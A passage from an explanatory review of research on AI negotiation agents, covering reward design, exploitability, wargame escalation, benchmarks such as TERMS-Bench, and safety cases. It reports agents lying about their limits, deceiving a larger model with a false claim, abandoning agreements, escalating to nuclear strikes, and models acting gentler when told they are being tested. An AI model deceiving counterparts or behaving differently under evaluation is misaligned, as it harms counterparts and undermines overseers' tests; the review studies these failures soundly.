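Ordinary training would give −1 for sharing and +1 for grabbing in both rows. With Advantage Alignment, the agent learns to share after a good round and grab after a bad one, which is close to tit-for-tat.

The agents also played about half of their training games against saved earlier versions of themselves. The formula needs both players' scores, so a firm would have to run both sides in its own simulations. Once trained, the agent needs only the information a negotiator would normally see.

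### Did the agents resist exploitation?

The table shows average earnings per round in Trust-and-Split.

| What training used | With its own kind | Against greedy agents | What the greedy agents got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both scores | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Compared with the agents trained on summed scores, the Advantage Alignment agents earned about 8 less with each other and about 9 more against greedy agents. The two kinds of agent differ more in the incentives they give a counterpart. A greedy agent earned 50.6 against the agents trained on summed scores, slightly more than those agents earned with each other, so it had no reason to change. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a greedy agent earned only 30.0, while another Advantage Alignment agent earned 41.6.

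Piche and colleagues tested this by freezing an agent and training a new one to earn as much as possible against it. New agents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. A new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned within about 50 training steps to take more and more of the coins. In some rounds it claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and let it have the coins.

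Simply telling a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the other two games. The training did more than the instruction, but it had serious limits:

- Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the method worked well when it worked. A developer would have to test each trained agent before using it.
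- All the successes came from one model family, Qwen 2.5. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. They did not adjust the settings for Olmo, so this may be fixable.
- The agents took advantage of counterparts that cooperated unconditionally, earning 44.9 to their 37.1 in Trust-and-Split and 134 to their 102.7 in Split No-Comm. An agent like this might treat an equal fairly and still squeeze a small supplier that never pushes back.
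- The games had only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for more, but not for language models that negotiate.

The games also left out accidents and any move more harmful than asking for too much, both of which matter in the supplier's dispute. No agent had to decide whether to withhold a shipment. An agent that punishes every bad round would do well in these games but could start a spiral of retaliation over a broken-down truck. Piche and colleagues did not measure how often their agents forgave, so it is unclear whether the agents would stay within the limit of about one third that the theory sets for the prisoner's dilemma.

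### A negotiator rewarded only for profit

A single firm might not care about the sum of both negotiators' scores. If its agent meets each counterpart only once, rewarding the agent for its own profit seems sensible and can produce a formidable bargainer.

In April 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized Qwen model to buy products from another model. The reward was verifiable, meaning that a program could calculate it from the result without anyone judging the conversation. For a completed deal it was

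reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

A buyer scores 1 if it pays the seller's cost, and 0 if it pays its whole budget or fails to reach a deal. If it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, it loses 1 point and the negotiation ends.

The buyer went through four phases in 60 rounds of training. It first learned to open with very low offers. Sellers then began to refuse, and the number of deals fell. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and the number of deals recovered. Finally, it lowered its opening offers again but kept sellers talking for longer, and this time the number of deals did not fall.

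One test item was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the model opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60 it offered $56 and revealed that this was its maximum. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, adding, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The reward rose from 0 to about 0.79.

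Across 128 test products, the trained buyer averaged 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4, and both reached deals about 92% of the time. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer still averaged more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did as a buyer (0.41 to 0.18), but it closed only 75% of deals instead of 91%. When sellers insulted and threatened it, it still earned at least twice as much as GPT-5.4. So training can produce an agent that doesn't give in to a bad deal when the other side is hostile, which is half of what a restrained negotiator needs.

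The buyer claimed a limit $26 below its real one, and the reward did not penalize the lie. The reward also did not depend on the seller's result, the seller's willingness to deal again or the buyer's reputation. The buyer had no means of harm except walking away, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have used a threat that raised its reward, but nothing in the reward formula would have discouraged one.

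Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later used the same kind of reward to train a seller that faces several buyers at once (*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*). They argue that ordinary training for politeness makes models concede too much, which turns their fluency into "a financial liability". They have good evidence that untrained models bargain badly, but a model can stop conceding too much without lying about its limits.

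Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured how such training affects honesty. They rewarded a smaller Qwen model for its own bargaining profit, with no reward for deception, and GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of its messages from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Training a model as a seller lowered its rating by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money.

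When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than before training, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gain. Piche and colleagues found the same problem in their games. Training for profit can look excellent when only one side has had it, but leave everyone worse off when both have.

A negotiator trained to maximize profit does not always take all its gains from the other side. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers on contracts with seven to ten terms. In their two largest models, buyers' losses equalled about 90% of the sellers' gains when training made small adjustments at each step. When the adjustments were three times as large, buyers' losses equalled only about half of the sellers' gains, and the two sides' combined result improved. They trained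 each version only once, so the difference could be luck. But a developer who looks only at the seller's score would not know how much of the improvement came at the buyer's expense.

### Calming a model without retraining it

A user who cannot retrain a model can still change its settings and instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter tested such changes in a version of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues described earlier. One small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, and they ran each setup ten times.

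One change lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, from 1 to 0.01. Another added a reflection prompt, which told the model to write private thoughts about how to de-escalate before choosing its actions. The researchers tested the changes separately, and each cut posturing by over 40% and violent escalation by over 80%. With the reflection prompt, the model took no nuclear actions.

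| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Prompt to balance goals against risks | 28% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 48% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 57% |

Telling the model about escalation had much less effect than having it work out how to avoid escalation in the case at hand. An instruction such as "before you reply, write down two ways to lower the tension without changing our price" would therefore probably help the supplier's agent more than a page of theory. This is easy to try, but the evidence comes from one small model and may not apply to current ones.

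Lowering the temperature is a less dependable remedy. It makes a model choose its most likely words more consistently, which helps if the model is rarely violent. If its most likely response to a crisis is to attack, lowering the temperature should make it attack more often. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of Touchent's test, so less randomness would not have helped there.

The study did not measure whether the calmer agents were also easier to exploit. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game cannot assess whether nations achieved their goals. All eight nations received the same change, so the calmer agents met only other calm agents. The agents trained on summed scores also looked excellent under those conditions, as did GPT-5.2 when it played a copy of itself in Payne's games. An 80% fall in violence could come from skilled diplomacy or from nations letting their neighbours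 take what they wanted.

The reflection prompt also covered only risk reduction. A negotiator should be prompted to consider what it must protect as well, because a model that considers only how to lower tension may concede because that is quickest.

### Can more texts on de-escalation help?

If models escalate partly because they were trained on so much text about threats and resolve, as Panda and Reddie suggest, developers could add more text about ending disputes. Nobody has shown that this works for negotiators, but *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related result. Models did better on tests of alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, after their training text included more positive writing about AI. The effect lasted through later training. Adding this writing only in the last 10% of pretraining, the first stage, in which models learn from text, gave most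 of the benefit, so a developer would not have to start a model from scratch.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes how to run such an experiment. The researchers generate documents that convey a chosen fact, rule or motivation, mix them in equal parts with ordinary text, and train a model on the mixture before teaching it to follow instructions. They vary the amount from a million to a billion tokens (pieces of words). A developer could do the same with documents about negotiators who refuse an ultimatum and keep delivering.

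If every story about de-escalation in those documents ends with someone giving way, the model may learn that this is how disputes end. The documents should also include stories of people who hold their price, who stop a shipment for good reason and resume it on time, and who walk away from a bad deal. They should give full accounts of cases such as the Cuban missile crisis, including the concession that Kennedy kept secret.

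### Practice against different opponents

An agent that trains against only one kind of counterpart can learn habits that fail with others. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested training against varied opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, using small neural networks instead of language models. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. Agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the opponent's moves.

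These agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that knew from the start whom they faced, so having to work out the opponent's strategy was essential to cooperation.

Agents that had practised against many fixed strategies learned to adapt during a game, which made them exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze one and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, steering it into cooperating while keeping the larger share. When two agents that could both extort played each other, they came to cooperate because each pushed the other toward it. A negotiator that adapts to its counterpart but cannot push back would be open to the same extortion.

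*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that language models can also influence what an opponent learns, leading it to cooperate in some games and to become exploitable in others. A firm that regularly trains its agent on recent negotiations should therefore watch for counterparts that are shaping the agent's behavior. If the supplier's agent concedes after each ultimatum and the supplier then trains it on the deals it closed, the manufacturer is in effect helping to train it to concede.

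The kind of variety matters too. Piche and colleagues' agents practised against older versions of themselves, but they all became greedy without the extra term in the formula. Tabacof and Joglekar trained one small seller with adjustments ten times the usual size, using two OpenAI models as buyers. Most of its gain came against a newer OpenAI model, and it did much less well against one from Anthropic. The seller probably learned more about handling OpenAI's models than about selling in general.

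Useful practice partners for the supplier's agent would include a manufacturer whose ultimatum is genuine, one that is bluffing, one that asks for more after every concession, and one whose payment is late because of a bank error. The agent can't succeed with all of them by responding the same way each time. In these studies, the closest equivalent to such a group is a set of fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma.

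### Rewarding the whole relationship

A reward can also count what happens after the deal. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains models in simulated social situations with a reward that includes whether a conversation improves or harms the relationship. In one example, the trained model persuades another camper to share the only blanket on a cold night. *SocialRL* (2026) scores each turn of a conversation on progress toward the speaker's goal and effect on the relationship. Its models outperformed those trained with comparable methods, though commercial models were still stronger in several settings.

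These studies show that developers can train for a goal and a relationship together. But a relationship score encourages submission if the agent can raise it by conceding. For example, the manufacturer would presumably be very satisfied with a supplier that always accepts 36.

A better reward would count the money the relationship brings the principal. Suppose the supplier and the manufacturer negotiate once a year for three years. If the supplier's agent gets 60 in the first year by threatening, the manufacturer leaves, and the supplier makes 35 in each of the other two years. An agent that gives in to ultimatums gets 40 every year, and one that holds firm without threats gets 50.

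| Conduct | Reward for the first year only | Reward for all three years |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 60 | 130 |
| Giving in | 40 | 120 |
| Holding firm without threats | 50 | 150 |

The three-year reward favours restraint without a separate bonus for being nice, but only because the simulated manufacturer leaves after a threat. The agent would learn to threaten every year if the manufacturer never left, and to give in if it left whenever the agent refused an offer. So the simulated counterparts must react much as real ones do, which a firm can check against its own records of which customers left and why.

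The reward for failing to agree matters just as much. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), an AI judge scores the agreed answer from 0 to 5, and a negotiation without agreement gets 0. Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers got −0.3 for no deal, while the worst possible contract earned 0. Those rewards make sense if any agreement is better than none, but in the supplier's dispute they would teach the agent to accept 10 when arbitration would bring 35. The reward for no deal should equal the breakdown value. Liu and colleagues' first study came close to this by giving the buyer a negative reward for any deal on products that cost the seller more than the buyer's budget, so the buyer learned to walk away.

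A developer can also reduce the reward for conduct the principal does not want. The supplier's threat gained it 0.5 on average, but the manufacturer lost 6 on average from the withheld shipments. If the reward subtracted a tenth of that loss, the threat would be worth −0.1 and the agent would learn not to make it. This penalty would not push the agent to concede, because refusing an offer inflicts no such harm. The agent could still learn to threaten harm that it never has to carry out, so the developer would need to penalise unauthorised threats as well.

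Developers have tried parts of this approach. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Liao and others that detected a bargaining model's false statements and reduced its reward for them. Researchers have also fine-tuned models to respond to threats to burn money as they would to threats of real harm. But none of these studies gave a language model a way to hurt its counterpart, trained it with a reward for the whole relationship and a penalty for harm, and then tried to exploit it. Until someone does, the case for combining these elements rests on arithmetic and on results from simpler games.

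## How can a test tell skilled restraint from weakness?

Suppose a developer combines these rewards and trains an agent for the supplier. Counting how many of the agent's negotiations end peacefully in a deal would not be enough to show that the training worked, because an agent that always gives in would get a perfect score.

### A score that favours the wrong agent

Suppose three agents each represent the supplier in 100 disputes, with 100 at stake in each. The manufacturer's agent responds fairly to a fair offer in half of the disputes and pushes for more until it meets resistance in the other half.

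The submissive agent settles every dispute, getting 50 from fair counterparts and 36 from pushy ones. The restrained agent also gets 50 from fair counterparts. It resists the 50 pushy ones, of which 40 settle at 48 and 10 go to arbitration, where the supplier gets 35. The threatening agent gets 55 in 80 disputes. In the other 20, it withholds a shipment and still ends up in arbitration, which leaves the supplier with 25 and the manufacturer with 15.

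| Agent | Disputes settled | Supplier's average | Average total for both sides | Average harm to the manufacturer from withheld goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive | 100% | 43 | 100 | 0 |
| Restrained | 90% | 47.7 | 97 | 0 |
| Threatening | 80% | 49 | 88 | 4 |

The submissive agent reaches the most settlements and the highest total for both sides, and the threatening agent gets the highest average for the supplier. The restrained agent looks best only when we consider the supplier's result and the harm together.

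The gap between the agents' scores also depends on the mix of counterparts. The submissive and restrained agents do equally well with fair counterparts, but with pushy ones they average 36 and 45.4 respectively. If only a tenth of the counterparts in a test were pushy, the overall gap would shrink from 4.7 to less than 1. A tester should therefore report results for each kind of counterpart separately.

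Real counterparts also learn. Manufacturers that push the submissive agent get 64 instead of 50, so more of them will push, and the supplier's average will fall towards 36. Manufacturers that push the restrained agent average 48.6, slightly less than they would get by dealing fairly.

### Changing one fact at a time

A skilled negotiator responds to the facts, so a tester can run the same dispute twice with one fact changed and see whether the agent's conduct changes as it should.

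| Fact that changes | What the supplier's agent should do |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's ultimatum is genuine or a bluff | Consider 40 only if it is genuine |
| A payment is late by accident or on purpose | Excuse the accident, and limit its exposure if the delay is deliberate |
| The firms will meet once or every year | Resist pushing more firmly if they will meet again |
| The talks have a deadline or none | Make no new threats as the deadline approaches |
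| Arbitration would bring the supplier 35 or only 20 | Accept less if it must, without doing more harm |
| The manufacturer is from one country or another | Behave the same way |

The agent must be able to find out whether the other side is bluffing. If a bluffing manufacturer writes exactly what a serious one would and there is nothing to check, no agent can tell them apart, and the test measures luck. The tester should include evidence that the agent can get by asking, such as a bank record, and note whether it asks.

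Testers can also combine facts to build scenarios. *ARENA*, a simulation platform from the Dutch research institute HCSS, combines each of four ways a ceasefire in Ukraine might break down with each of four outside shocks, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The institute ran each of the 16 resulting scenarios ten times with simulated political leaders. It presents the results as hypotheses rather than forecasts.

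Ten runs can reveal common behaviour but easily miss rare behaviour. An agent that retaliates in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not retaliating in any of ten runs. A tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in 1% of them.

Some of the runs should put the agent in a losing position, which is where Claude Opus 4.6's restraint failed in Touchent's nuclear scenario.

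### An adversary that looks for weaknesses

A fixed set of opponents tests only for weaknesses the designers thought of. To find others, a developer can train an adversary against the frozen agent, as Piche and colleagues did. The agent's exploitability is the adversary's average result minus what a fair counterpart would get.

An adversary that learned to push would gain 64 − 50 = 14 against the submissive agent. It would lose 1.4 by pushing the restrained agent, so it would need another trick to gain anything, such as inventing a bank error to excuse every late payment.

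An adversary may gain little against an agent only because the developer trained the adversary badly. The developer should therefore use the same method to train an adversary against an agent known to be weak. If that adversary can't exploit the weak agent either, the small gain against the new agent is little evidence that the new agent is hard to exploit.

### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because an undesirable agent can do well on any one of them.

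| Measure | How to calculate it | Who could do well on it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's result | Average payoff, counting failed talks at the breakdown value | An agent that threatens weak counterparts |
| Joint result | Average total for both sides | An agent that accepts anything |
| Harm done | Losses the agent inflicts beyond those of a breakdown | An agent that accepts anything |
| Exploitability | A trained adversary's gain over a fair counterpart | An agent that never agrees to a deal |
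| Off-ramps | How often the agent offers a way to stop escalating, and takes a reasonable one | An agent that pays for every exit |
| Words and deeds | Share of promises kept and threats carried out | An agent that carries out every threat, however foolish |
| Recovery | Share of accidental escalations that end quickly without a concession | An agent that often escalates by accident and then backs down |

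If a developer averaged harm, exploitability and the principal's result into one score, a high profit could offset a lot of harm. It would be safer to set limits on harm and exploitability, then compare the principal's results among the agents that stay within those limits.

### High deal rates and poor deals

TERMS-Bench is the most careful existing test of the principal's result. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models haggle over a price in 1,800 negotiations each. A program with fixed rules made all the counterpart's decisions, and a language model only worded the messages. The researchers knew the counterpart's limit and rules, so they could tell whether a poor result was the agent's fault.

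They also tested simple programs that conceded a fixed share of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. The table's last column translates the results to the supplier's dispute, where the bargaining range is 35 to 65.

| Agent | Possible deals reached | Share of the range captured, counting missed deals as zero | Equivalent result for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 55.8 |
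| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 53.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 50.7 |
| Program conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 46.6 |
| Program conceding 1% | 92.2% | 27.3% | 43.2 |

A firm that looked only at deal rates would rank the 30% program level with Doubao and ahead of Claude. Stubbornness is no better, since the 1% program lost more deals than the 30% program and got worse terms in the deals it closed.

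In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides. Almost every model avoided a deal in all of these, so the strong models were weak in the terms they accepted, not in their ability to walk away.

All 13 models earned less from counterparts whose messages revealed whether they were conciliatory or aggressive than from counterparts whose messages revealed little, even though the extra information should have helped. The difference was statistically clear for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much, while pressure made them brittle. The effect shrank in a version based on Amazon price histories, perhaps because a known market price gave the agents a firmer reference point.

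In TERMS-Bench, most of the models did worst against a counterpart that bargained hard. But that counterpart followed preset rules and did not learn, so the benchmark does not measure exploitability. It also does not measure whether models refrain from harm, because neither side could do anything worse than walk away.

The researchers also linked negotiations into longer sessions in which each agent had to cover its costs. The five strongest models survived every session, but GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of them. A test of single deals can miss small losses that eventually ruin a firm.

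### Conceding late and conceding too much

Some researchers measure the pattern of an agent's offers as well as the result. *LLM Rationalis?* fits an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer in round *x* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *a* sets how abruptly the offers change, *b* how far they move, *c* when they move and *d* the level they centre on. Most of the movement happens within a window of about 1.32/|*a*| rounds. If the talks last *T* rounds, the Concession-Rigidity Index is

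CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*|*T*)

If the window takes up two of eight rounds, the index is 0.75, which means a brief burst of concessions and little movement otherwise. If it takes up six, the index is 0.25.

The researchers used a house sale in which the seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. On an index of when a negotiator concedes, human sellers scored 0.72 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller. The median price for human sellers was $230,000, but GPT-4o-mini typically sold for $225,000, the least it could accept. An agent can therefore look as rigid as a person on this index and still concede all the way to its limit.

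An average score hides this kind of weakness because each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The model's average gain is $5,000 whether the price is $225,000, where the seller gains nothing and the buyer gains $10,000, or $230,000, where each gains $5,000.

The study's matched scenarios are more informative. The researchers varied each side's alternatives and time pressure across six versions of the sale. GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000 in all six when it had details of the house, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. These are small, older models, but the method would work just as well on current ones.

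### Do agents keep their word?

Testing whether agents keep agreements is easier when they have to act after they talk. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents exchanged messages about how to share a stock of materials, then placed their orders separately. If their combined orders exceeded the stock, neither earned anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds each.

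An AI judge found threatening language in only 2.4% of rounds, but an abandoned agreement in 17.1%. A test that searched for hostile words would have missed most of the abandoned agreements. Some agents ignored a plan they had proposed themselves and calculated their order from scratch. Others dropped the plan when they noticed a more profitable order. Both failures harm the counterpart equally, but a developer would fix the first with better record-keeping and the second with different incentives.

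When the researchers showed one pair of models everything about each other's projects, the rate of abandoned agreements barely changed, falling from 14.8% to 13.8%.

The agents recovered well from obvious failures. After a round in which the orders exceeded the stock, they earned something in the next round 83.3% of the time. They were worse at improving a mediocre result. When a round had worked but could have gone better, they repeated the same orders 29.2% of the time.

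The judge's label for recovery from a misunderstanding is less useful. It appears in 23.8% of rounds, while the label for misunderstandings appears in 21.4%, so 23.8% cannot be a success rate. The judge and human coders also agreed least on this label, with agreement of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.40 or more for the others.

Yao and colleagues based this comparison on 40 rounds. A random sample of that size would contain about one threat, too few to show whether the judge recognises threats. Anyone who uses an AI judge to count threats should check it on a sample with many threats, including polite ones.

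### Would the agent behave the same way outside the test?

A test that offers only a few answers can fail to distinguish skilled restraint from weakness. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 foreign policy scenarios and swapped the countries in them to make 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended escalation significantly less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping the countries also revealed a bias in many models, which recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

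Jensen and colleagues say that such questions often have no correct answer. The benchmark also doesn't simulate what happens after a model answers, so a low escalation rate could come from a skilled diplomat or from one that would surrender the next day. The benchmark is useful for measuring a model's tendencies, but it cannot show whether those tendencies serve the country the model is advising.

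*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, a 2024 study, let models write their own answers instead of choosing from a menu. An agent can then propose an exchange or a pause that no menu includes, but someone has to judge what each answer means.

A model's conduct in role-play may also partly reflect assumptions about how a game should be played. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but played when the same choice was part of a game. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that wargames between language models provide data about the models, and that commentators who draw sweeping conclusions about war from them misunderstand what wargames are for. Testers do want data about the model, but they have to make the test resemble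 the agent's real work.

Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and tried all 32 combinations. In half of the 12,800 runs, he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

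That sentence lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support.

A negotiating agent that knows it is being tested for restraint might likewise seem gentler and pay less attention to its bargaining position. The experiment does not show that the models were deceiving anyone, or that they would recognise an unannounced test. An easy check, which Chupilkin recommends, is to run the same scenarios with and without the announcement and report both results.

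AI judges can share the blind spots of the models they assess. In Pan and colleagues' study, for example, one GPT-5.6 model found far less misconduct in another GPT-5.6 model than in Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference may be real, but it would be more convincing if a judge from a third developer also found it. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies the practices of wargame umpires to AI grading, cites a proposal to replace single judges with panels of different models.

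A panel of AI judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of veiled threats and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses about 10%, but it still misses 20% if all three miss the same threats. Software can record prices, payments and withheld shipments without any judge, so a tester should use AI judges only for what depends on language.

### Can an agent pass its way to safety?

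Matlin argues that a wargame can expose an agent's failures but cannot certify that the agent is safe. He thinks no wargame run with language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

One of his concerns is that a language model may both play a side and determine what happens after each move. For example, a model that determines how a late shipment affects the manufacturer could turn a day's delay into a factory closure, leaving the supplier's agent with a crisis that its own conduct did not cause. Fixed rules like those in TERMS-Bench prevent this, though they also limit what can happen.

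The arithmetic supports Matlin on certification. If an agent does no unauthorised harm in 300 test negotiations, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a firm that holds 10,000 negotiations a year could see 100 harmful acts. This estimate assumes that real counterparts behave like those in the test, but some will look for weaknesses the test missed.

Nobody demands a safety case for human negotiators or advisers, but there is more reason to demand one for a model, because its flaws can spread across thousands of negotiations. A more serious objection is that no one yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for open-ended diplomacy, so demanding one amounts to a ban for now. A ban on relying on these games for military use seems reasonable, because the usual checks are missing. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that AI developers largely regulate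 their own safety testing, and that the tests they must pass before selling a model do not cover military decision support. It also reports that language models have already helped to select targets in Iran.

The auditor should also be independent, because a company should not be the only judge of a product it helps build. Scale AI helped write the foreign policy benchmark, and according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), it also works with the US government on military planning systems that use language models. This does not show that the benchmark is biased.

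For ordinary contracts, a full safety case could cost more than the disputes it covers. A firm can write a much shorter one if it limits what the agent can do. Suppose the supplier's ordering software lets the agent withhold at most one shipment from any customer. The agent can then cost the manufacturer no more than 20 by withholding goods, even if testing failed to reveal its worst behavior. The harm from an AI that advises a government in a nuclear crisis has no such limit, because it depends on what leaders do with the advice.
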